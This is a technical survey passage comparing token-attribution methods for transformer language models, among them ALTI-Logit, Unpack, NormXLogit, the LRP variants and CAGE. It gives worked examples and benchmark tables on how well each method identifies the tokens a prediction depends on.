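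Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on contrastive explanations like those of Yin and Neubig. For "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 scored "has" 3.1 logits higher than "have", and ALTI-Logit attributed most of this difference to "report", the word that makes the verb singular. Across several GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, it consistently ranked the deciding words higher than gradients and deletion did.

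The experiment also included a version without re-attribution, which credits each token with everything its position adds to the prediction. This version did about as well as ALTI-Logit on most tasks. ALTI-Logit, which passes the importance back to earlier tokens, did better when the word that determined the prediction was far away, especially for subject-verb agreement.

ALTI-Logit's token scores also exclude the feed-forward blocks' direct contributions to the logit. This omission matters because the same paper finds that these blocks help the model choose grammatical words.

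Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) passes importance back through the individual components that add to the running sum. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), the method measures each component's contribution with the same formula as ALTI's numerator. Its scores are never negative and don't depend on which next token we want to explain.

### Credit through queries and keys

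All the methods above treat the attention weights as fixed, but a token can also matter because it changes where a head attends. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Alice". Researchers had earlier found that some of its heads detect the repeated name and others then change the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. The second "Bob" therefore helps steer the model away from predicting "Bob", even though the model copies "Alice".

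Unpack, the method of Chen and colleagues, also assigns credit for the attention weights. It starts with each component's contribution to the target logit and works backwards. At an attention head, it first divides the credit among the source positions according to how much each weighted vector contributed in the relevant direction. It then divides each position's share into three equal parts:

- The value part goes to the components that built the value vector.
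- The key part goes to the components at the source position that affected the similarity score.
- The query part goes to the components at the receiving position that affected the same score.

This works because the similarity is a dot product, so if we hold one side fixed, the score is a sum over the components that add up to the other side. The equal thirds are a convention, since nothing in the model implies that queries and values should get the same credit. In feed-forward blocks, Unpack divides a neuron's credit in proportion to the contributions to its input, which is essentially what DecompX does with its single slope.

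Signed contributions can nearly cancel, and dividing by their sum then produces enormous shares. For contributions $r_i$, Unpack therefore replaces the sum in the denominator with

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\cdot\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\ 0.8\sum_i |r_i|\Big)$$

In the earlier example with scores of 5 and −4, the denominator becomes 7.2 instead of 1, so the shares are 69% and −56% instead of 500% and −400%. This keeps the scores stable, but the shares now add up to only 14% of the credit, so Unpack does not strictly conserve it. The safeguard seems necessary, because in a small test on 15 prompts the ranking was no better than chance without it. Every setting from 0.2 upwards gave usable rankings.

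Chen and colleagues checked the traced routes against the known mechanism for the name task. The heads that steer the choice of name had a median rank of 1 among the attention heads feeding the queries of the name-copying heads, but only 10 among those feeding their keys. This pattern matches the earlier experiments.

The token scores show less benefit. For 300 short text passages, Chen and colleagues set GPT-2 small's input embeddings to zero one after another, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. The area between the two resulting probability curves was 0.085 for Unpack and 0.084 for their own implementation of Information Flow Routes. Two relevance propagation methods had areas of 0.066 and 0.049, and random rankings were close to zero. Assigning credit through queries and keys therefore brought no clear gain on ordinary text. Information Flow Routes did this well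 with scores that ignore the target, which suggests that the experiment is a weak test of whether an explanation is specific to the predicted token.

Unpack's signed scores are more informative on the name task. When Chen and colleagues asked what favoured "Bob" over "Alice", the first "Bob" had 22% of the total positive credit and the second had 7%. In three of five Pythia models, the second occurrence had negative credit, which Information Flow Routes cannot show. We would expect negative credit if the second occurrence suppresses its own name.

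Using the vectors also prevented the first-token problem. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight and neuron activation alone, the start-of-text token had the highest score in 32% of the name prompts. It never had the highest score when they used the vectors each source contributed.

A large contribution doesn't mean that a component is necessary to the model. Components in the first layer received high credit whether or not a name was repeated, while components known to matter for the task received much less credit without the repetition. Chen and colleagues had to compare matched prompts to tell the two groups apart.

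### Scores without tracing

NormXLogit, the method of Abbasi and colleagues, doesn't follow information through the layers at all. It takes the vector $x_i^L$ at each token's position after the last layer and applies the classifier's output layer to it, as if that token were the classification token. The score is the resulting logit for the predicted label $\hat{y}$, multiplied by the length of the token's input embedding $x_i^0$:

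$$s_i = \lVert x_i^0 \rVert_2 \cdot \mathrm{head}(x_i^L)_{\hat{y}}$$

The length gives more weight to rarer and more informative words. Abbasi and colleagues argue that the logit is meaningful because the residual connections preserve much of each token's identity up to the last layer.

They compared the methods on BERT for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They masked 10% to 90% of the tokens and averaged the results, so the values aren't comparable with those for ALTI above. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better:

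| Method | SST-2 compr. | MNLI compr. | QNLI compr. | SST-2 suff. | MNLI suff. | QNLI suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 | 0.165 | 0.221 | 0.163 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 | 0.171 | 0.381 | 0.265 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 | 0.064 | 0.157 | 0.109 |

NormXLogit beat Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness for all three tasks, but DecompX beat both on each. On sufficiency, NormXLogit was slightly worse than random for MNLI and barely better than random for QNLI. Abbasi and colleagues explain that NormXLogit finds tokens that matter in context but can't support the prediction on their own.

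NormXLogit beat DecompX at comprehensiveness on a fourth task, rating how similar two sentences are. After the tokens each method ranked highest were masked, BERT's ratings had an average correlation with the correct ratings of 0.281 for NormXLogit and 0.336 for DecompX (lower is better). But this comparison used the lengths of DecompX's final vectors instead of its signed scores, which removes one of its main advantages. Ranking tokens by embedding length alone gave 0.321, although embedding length contains no information about how the model processed the sentences.

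Abbasi and colleagues didn't apply DecompX to Llama 2, where the results were also mixed. On film reviews, NormXLogit had a comprehensiveness of 0.341, while all three gradient methods scored below the random baseline of 0.256. On MNLI, NormXLogit's sufficiency was again worse than random (0.432 against 0.404).

NormXLogit's success is surprising because BERT's classifier reads only the final vector of the classification token, while NormXLogit takes its logits from the final vectors at the other positions, which have no effect on the prediction. A method can therefore do well on comprehensiveness by finding words strongly associated with the label, without describing how those words influenced the output. DecompX's lead on both measures suggests that tracing helps, at least for BERT classifiers. But on MNLI its lead in comprehensiveness is only 0.03, and that gain alone would hardly justify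 the extra work.

A further experiment raises doubts about the grammatical tests used for Value Zeroing and ALTI-Logit. Abbasi and colleagues used sentences in which one word determines whether another should be singular or plural. They scored each token in RoBERTa by the logit its vector gave to the word "plural", regardless of which word the model had to predict. This method picked out the deciding words better than any other they compared. A method can therefore pick out these words because of what the token vectors represent, even if its scores don't depend on the prediction they are supposed to explain.

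NormXLogit has another limitation in models that generate text, where each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a question follows a passage, the passage's final vectors are the same whatever the question is. The question can therefore affect NormXLogit's scores for the passage only by changing which output token they explain.

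## Passing relevance backwards from the output

DecompX follows each input token's contribution forwards through the model, so at every position it has to keep a separate vector for every input token. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output value, such as a logit. It divides this value into shares, called relevance, among the inputs of the last layer. It then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and continues until it reaches the token embeddings. Bach and colleagues proposed LRP in 2015 for networks that classify images, and later researchers had to add rules for the parts of a transformer that those networks lacked.

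### Proportional shares in a linear layer

Suppose neuron $j$ in a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has received relevance $R_j$ from the layer above. Each input then gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming enormous when $z_j$ is close to zero.

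For example, suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the neuron's value is 4. If its relevance is 8 and we ignore $\epsilon$, the first input gets 6/4 × 8 = 12 and the second gets −2/4 × 8 = −4. The shares add up to 8. An input's total relevance is the sum of its shares from all the neurons it feeds.

LRP also assigns a share of the relevance to a neuron's bias. With a bias of 4, the neuron's value would be 8. The inputs would get 6 and −2, and the remaining 4 would stay with the bias. Token scores from LRP therefore add up exactly to the output only if the model has no biases.

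An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. Combined with the linear rule, this gives the same split as DecompX's single slope. As in DecompX, opposing contributions that switch a neuron off therefore get no credit.

In a linear layer, LRP gives the same result as gradient times input. If $R_j$ equals $z_j$ times the target's slope $g_j$ with respect to $z_j$, the rule without $\epsilon$ becomes

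$$R_i = \sum_j z_i w_{ij}\, g_j = z_i g_i$$

because $\sum_j w_{ij} g_j$ is the slope for $z_i$. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that the rules for a transformer's other layers also reduce to gradient times input, as long as the software uses altered slopes for some non-linear operations. The model's output stays the same and only the backward pass changes. The main variants of LRP for transformers differ in how they alter these slopes.

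### Products, softmax and normalisation

An attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2. Gradient times input assigns a relevance of 2 to the weight (4 × 0.5) and 2 to the value (0.5 × 4), so the total relevance doubles from 2 to 4. Further products can double it again.

The softmax poses a different problem for proportional rules. If all the attention scores entering it are zero, the weights are equal and the head still outputs the average of the value vectors. None of the scores contributed to this output, so a proportional rule cannot divide it among them.

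Layer normalisation makes relevance disappear when gradient times input is used to pass it backwards. It turns both (6, 2), which has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and (3, 1) into (1, −1). Because doubling the input vector doesn't change the output, gradient times input gives the vector's components relevances that add up to zero, whatever the output value is.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf responded by giving up strict conservation. Their method uses LRP to find the relevance of each attention weight, multiplies it by the weight's gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does. The resulting token scores depend on the target, unlike those from plain rollout, but they no longer sum to the logit. Arras and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it conserves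 relevance in the attention layer only by rescaling it afterwards, and because earlier work had found it numerically unstable.

### Freezing the attention weights

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, restored conservation by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation used in normalisation as constants. An attention head is then linear in its value vectors, which receive all the relevance, and normalisation is linear in its inputs. In the example above, the first output becomes 0.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 for the first input and −0.5 for the second.

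Papers call this method CP-LRP, TransformerLRP or LRP. Like DecompX and ALTI-Logit, it gives a token no credit for changing where a head attends.

### Halving the relevance of a product

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights. At every product, it gives half of the relevance to each factor. The weight's half then has to pass through the softmax. If $e_i$ is an attention score, $a_i$ is the resulting weight and $R(a_i)$ is that weight's relevance, the score gets

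$$R(e_i) = e_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k)\Big)$$

This is simply gradient times input for the softmax. AttnLRP then divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

Suppose a head reads two tokens with scores of 1 and 0, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If their values are 4 and 0, the output is 2.92. The two methods divide it as follows:

| Method | Value vectors | Queries and keys | Lost in the softmax |
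|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2.92 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | 0.39 | 1.07 |

More than a third of the relevance disappears under AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. If both scores were 0, the head would still output 2, so it makes sense that the scores receive no relevance for an output that doesn't depend on them. But because of this loss, AttnLRP's token scores can add up to much less than the logit.

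### Sending the target backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a very similar method loses. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) starts from the output column that gives the target token's logit. It carries this column backwards through the layers, adjusting it at each one, until every input position has its own "effective target". A token's score is its embedding multiplied by the effective target at its position.

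LTP holds normalisation fixed and uses AttnLRP's softmax rule. Like AttnLRP, it sends half of each head's backward signal through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. The feed-forward blocks of models such as Llama multiply two projections of the same vector, one of which acts as a gate, and LTP sends half of the signal through each. With these default settings, LTP therefore seems to be nearly the same as AttnLRP in a different notation.

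On 200 short factual statements, the softmax rule absorbed about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer. Jantsch and colleagues call this a small proportion, but if they used Llama-3.1-8B, their main model, losing 2.3% of the original logit in each of its 32 layers would remove about 74% of it. This is consistent with the normalised gap of 0.73 they report between the summed token scores and the logit. For ordinary gradient times input, the gap was 1.01, about what we would expect if the scores summed to zero.

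LTP nevertheless did well in deletion tests. Jantsch and colleagues zeroed the embeddings of the top tokens, then zeroed everything except the top tokens, and compared the probability of the correct next token in the two cases. These are the differences between the areas under the two curves for Llama-3.1-8B (higher is better):

| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
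|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Averaged attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

DePass is a 2025 method that splits the model's vectors during a forward pass. LTP's lead is large on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, but small on questions about a passage, where the answer is in one place. The main comparison includes neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP, so it is evidence that this way of passing relevance backwards works, but it doesn't show whether LTP improves on AttnLRP.

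LTP can also score attention heads. Jantsch and colleagues compared these scores with those from activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt and measures what changes. On the task with Alice and Bob, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 across 1,024 heads, and 14 heads appeared in both top-20 lists. The rank correlation was only 0.39 because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. These results give direct causal support for the largest head scores, but not for the token scores.

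### Relevance on positions

Some transformers add a position vector $P_i$ to each token's embedding $E_i$, so relevance that reaches the sum belongs partly to the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers drop the position's share. Their method divides the relevance between $E_i$ and $P_i$ by the usual proportional rule.

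In DeiT, a family of image transformers whose tokens are patches of an image, they found that the positions received 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

Llama and many other recent language models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one more factor in a product and give it half the relevance that reaches the rotated query or key. This works only with methods like AttnLRP that send relevance through the attention weights. Their combined method, PA-LRP, adds each token's positional relevance from all layers to the relevance of its embedding.

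For Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on film reviews, PA-LRP raised the area under the activation curve from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796 (higher is better) and lowered a measure of prediction error from 7.63 to 6.52. The gains were smaller for next-token prediction with Llama-3 8B (0.559 to 0.562 on the first measure). For TinyLlama, the prediction error fell 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92. The paper's text reports a 51% drop, but that figure matches the result for positional relevance alone, which lowered the error to 3.92.

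Positions alone seem to explain a film review surprisingly well, probably because of how the positional score is calculated. With rotated queries and keys, half the relevance that passes through a token's queries and keys is assigned to its position, whether or not word order mattered. The positional score may therefore mostly show which tokens influenced attention.

Bakish and colleagues also prove that their rules conserve relevance if the rest of the method does. However, their final scores keep only the positive parts, so they don't add up to the output either. One of their proofs uses a head whose attention depends only on distance and whose value vectors are the same for every token. Earlier LRP methods give every token a score of zero in this case, which Bakish and colleagues consider unfaithful. Whether it is unfaithful depends on how a token is removed. Replacing a word would change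 nothing in such a model, so zero is correct for the words themselves, but deleting a position could still change the output.

### When other tokens compensate

In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) describe an effect they call attention self-repair, in which the softmax can hide an important attention score. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we remove the first score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores.

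Gradients miss these scores too. If $g_i$ is the slope of the target with respect to the weight $a_i$, the slope with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = a_i\Big(g_i - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big)$$

In the example, the slopes $g$ are 1, 1 and 0. For either of the first two tokens, this gives 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, changes the softmax in the backward pass only. It divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the weights, which makes the weights more even. Suppose the three scores are 4, 4 and 0. The real weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the slope for the first score is 0.0045. With the new weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, the slope rises to 0.030. It rises only because the third token's value differs from the other two. If all three values were the same, the slope would be zero with either set of weights.

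The rest of GIM comes from earlier fixes. It freezes the normalisation factor, as CP-LRP does, and halves the gradient at products, as AttnLRP does.

Edin and colleagues first checked that self-repair occurs in real models. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two highest attention scores together often changed the head's contribution by more than the sum of the two separate changes. They then compared attribution methods on seven models and six datasets by replacing tokens with a space. These are the comprehensiveness results for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, on the five models for which they report all four methods (higher is better):

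| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CP-LRP | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

GIM had the best results for most combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttnLRP here is at most 0.04, and it is clearly worse on the smaller Qwen model. Most of the improvement over gradient times input comes from the two older repairs, which work much better together than separately. Edin and colleagues concede they can't show that the higher temperature helps by counteracting self-repair, since it also changes the gradients in other ways. They chose the temperature partly using FEVER, though with a different model, Gemma-2 2B.

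### A comparison on subject and verb

Arras and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on AttnLRP, ran the first direct comparison of ALTI-Logit with CP-LRP and AttnLRP. For each model family, they used about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets". They applied each method to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

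A good explanation should give its highest score to the subject, which a grammar parser identified. The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Arras and colleagues included only sentences for which the model chose the correct verb:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
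| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

No method is best on every model. AttnLRP is far ahead on Llama, ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2, and the size of the gradient does as well as AttnLRP on BERT base. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why results differ so much between model families with such similar components. Gradient times input scores low, and CP-LRP and AttnLRP are both modified versions of it, so their improvement over it comes entirely from the modifications.

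The results also depend on the measure. AttnLRP put only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject in Llama 1B, though this was the highest share of any method on that model. Another measure counted a score as correct if it was positive on the subject and zero or negative elsewhere. Only gradient times input matched random scores on it, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure's assumption about signs was wrong. The labels also had a large effect. An earlier evaluation reported 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small because it always treated the first subject in the sentence as correct.

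The attractor nouns make this test harder than most, because a model that relied on the nearest noun would choose the wrong verb. But the test shares the main assumption of Yin and Neubig's, that the model relies on the grammatically decisive word. The inputs to GPT-2 and Llama also averaged only 11 tokens, so the results may not hold for long prompts.

Another way to test relevance scores is to adjust the model so that the scores shift, then check whether its answers improve. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP with models that answer questions about images. Before each new token, they adjusted the model's keys and values to move relevance from the text to the image, with a penalty for changing the next-token probabilities too much. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on questions about whether an object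 was present rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The share of caption sentences that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the captions also covered slightly fewer of the real objects. These results suggest that the image's overall relevance reflects something that affects the answers. They are weaker evidence for any single token's score, because the adjustments can change the model's behaviour in other ways.

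### Disagreement with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether LRP can replace leave-one-out while using less computation. It finds that LRP often can't, and suggests two causes.

The equal split at products depends on the order of multiplication. Take $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the last product gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to $x_1 x_2$, which then splits into 6 and 6. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the 12 instead:

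| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out (set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley values (reference of zeros) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

This violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. You and colleagues confirmed the problem with two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Both used attention without a softmax, shared the same weights and differed only in the order in which they multiplied queries, keys and values. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. Each network's AttnLRP scores had a correlation close to zero with its leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07).

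Invariance alone doesn't solve the problem. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for the two networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

You and colleagues also blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, because it uses the slope at the current scores. When several scores are large but similar, that slope can say little about what happens when one token disappears. To test this, they compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, on BERT classifiers for short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The table gives each method's correlation with leave-one-out, along with the gap between deleting the least important tokens first and deleting the most important first (higher is better for both):

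| Method | SST correlation | IMDB correlation | SST deletion gap | IMDB deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. When You and colleagues switched rules in one layer at a time, the change helped most in the middle and later layers. However, CP-LRP also avoids the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the softmax.

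A defender of LRP can reply that leave-one-out is a poor test because it measures the effect of removing an input, while LRP divides the output among the inputs. Leave-one-out also misses redundant evidence, which Edin and colleagues illustrate with Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so removing one changes nothing, yet both soldiers are responsible. Edin and colleagues would not credit a backup that contributes only after something else has failed.

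The deletion results in the table support the defence. Both forms of LRP did better than leave-one-out, and on the long reviews their gaps were more than twice as large. If the goal is to find the set of tokens the prediction depends on, copying leave-one-out more closely could make the scores worse.

The evidence that AttnLRP's softmax rule does harm also comes only from BERT. On FEVER, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on all five Llama and Qwen models. In the comparison by Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP was better than CP-LRP at finding the subject even on BERT, but worse on GPT-2.

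The objection about the order of multiplication is harder to answer, because it doesn't rely on leave-one-out. If the goal is to explain the computation and not just the function, different computations could reasonably get different scores. But the order in which a network multiplies three numbers seems too minor to double one input's share. Splitting the relevance equally among the three inputs would fix the example by giving each its Shapley value of 8.

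Attention raises the same question, since it combines a query, a key and a value. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the value and at most a quarter each to the query and key, while Unpack gives each a third. Jantsch and colleagues varied these proportions, along with the split in the feed-forward blocks, on factual statements. Token scores were best when the values and their feed-forward counterpart received 50–70% of the relevance, while scores for heads and neurons were best at about 20%.

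## Moving scores from generated text back to the prompt

Tracing importance through the layers explains one next-token prediction at a time. If the model has already written several sentences of reasoning, most of the importance usually goes to that reasoning. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single retrieval example. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the importance rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring 10% of prompt tokens contained 26% of the relevant evidence when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first.

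A method can also move importance back to the prompt by scoring the tokens that each reasoning token depends on, then passing the reasoning token's importance to those tokens.

### Summing over every path

CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), the method of Walker and Ewetz, applies a base method to every generated token and records the scores of all the tokens before it. This gives a table $T$ with one row per generated token. CAGE sets the negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

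$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s importance that goes directly to the earlier token $j$. The rows for prompt tokens are all zeros because importance stops at the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the model generates $g_1$, $g_2$ and then an answer:

| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
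| $g_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The direct scores of the two prompt tokens are tied at 0.05. To pass on the importance of $g_1$ and $g_2$, we first need to know how much each depends on the prompt in total. For $g_1$, this is 0.9 and 0.1. For $g_2$, it is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. The answer's final scores are then

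$$p_1: 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.64 = 0.678$$

$$p_2: 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.36 = 0.322$$

So $p_1$ matters about twice as much as $p_2$, mainly because the model used it to write $g_1$.

CAGE does this for all tokens at once:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

$A^2$ contains the two-step paths, $A^3$ the three-step paths, and so on. The sum is finite because every step leads to an earlier token. Every path reaches the prompt, so the final prompt scores for one generated token sum to 1.

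Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single token $\tau$, which adds $\sum_i A_{\tau i} A_i$ to the row $A_\tau$. If the rows $A_i$ are the original ones, this formula leaves out every path through more than one generated token. In the example, it gives 0.30 and 0.28, which sum to 0.58. The missing 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6) belongs to the path from the answer through $g_2$ and $g_1$, which the matrix formula includes. Nine tenths of this 0.42 should go to $p_1$.

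To explain several generated tokens, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$. $Y$ also gives the importance that passes through each generated token. For the answer, the importance passing through $g_1$ is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62. A diagram of $A$ can therefore show which reasoning steps the answer relied on.

### How well CAGE works

The experiments used sentences instead of single tokens as the unit of attribution. Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual method of adding up the direct scores on the prompt, using five base methods and four models (Llama 3 with 3B and 8B parameters, Qwen3 with 4B and 8B). For the two base methods that use Integrated Gradients, they averaged the token scores for each pair of sentences. The other three methods altered whole sentences.

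One test measured attribution coverage on arithmetic word problems, with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. If a problem has $n$ relevant sentences and sentence $j$ receives a share $r_j$ of the total importance, coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences for which

$$\frac{1}{2n} \le r_j \le \frac{3}{2n}$$

With four relevant sentences, for example, each must receive between 12.5% and 37.5%. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The gains depended heavily on the base method. These are averages over the four models:

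| Base method | Direct scores | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Context length probing is a variant of leave-one-out that measures the change in the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

Coverage has a serious weakness. A method that gives every sentence the same score gets a perfect 1 if filler sentences don't outnumber relevant ones. This would apply to the paper's own example, where the two kinds of sentence alternate. Re-attribution mixes many rows of scores and tends to even them out, which could raise coverage without making the scores more faithful.

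The deletion tests are better evidence. These tests replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, in order of score, and measured RISE and MAS. CAGE was better in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems. On the other two datasets, MorehopQA and Facts, it was 11% for both the larger and the smaller models. MorehopQA questions require several facts and often a further calculation, while in Facts, the model has to list three of nine claims.

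The size of the gain again varied. With leave-one-out scores for Qwen3-8B on MorehopQA, CAGE lowered RISE from 0.305 to 0.230. With context length probing on Facts, RISE only fell from 0.185 to 0.184. The base method often mattered more than re-attribution. For Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, Integrated Gradients with CAGE had a RISE of 0.412, while context length probing without CAGE had 0.332.

The best base method also depends on whether the measure is coverage or deletion. For Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic problems, Integrated Gradients with CAGE had higher coverage than leave-one-out with CAGE (0.58 against 0.43) but a worse RISE deletion score (0.196 against 0.154). Given the problem with coverage, the RISE result deserves more weight.

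### Scoring a whole span at once

CAGE has to run the base method for every generated token or sentence, which takes a long time when the reasoning is thousands of tokens long. FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, instead treats a span of tokens as one target. It uses ALTI's measure of how much shorter the output vector becomes without a source's contribution. For a span $S$, it adds up the output vectors $y_i$ and the contributions first:

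$$Y_S = \sum_{i \in S} y_i, \qquad Z_j = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij} f(x_j) = f(x_j) \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

The score of source $j$ in one attention head is then

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert Y_S \rVert_1 - \lVert Y_S - Z_j \rVert_1\big)$$

Because the vector $f(x_j)$ is the same for every token in the span, FlashTrace computes only one vector per source and head and multiplies it by the sum of the attention weights. It normalises the scores in each layer, including a score for the residual connection, and adds them over heads and layers.

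Adding the vectors first can lose information. Suppose a span has two output vectors, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and a source contributes (1, 0) to both. Removing that contribution shortens the first vector, so the source would get a positive score for the first token. But the two vectors sum to (0, 0), which can't get any shorter, so the source gets a score of zero for the span. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that opposing vectors could cancel, but say they did not see this harm the results.

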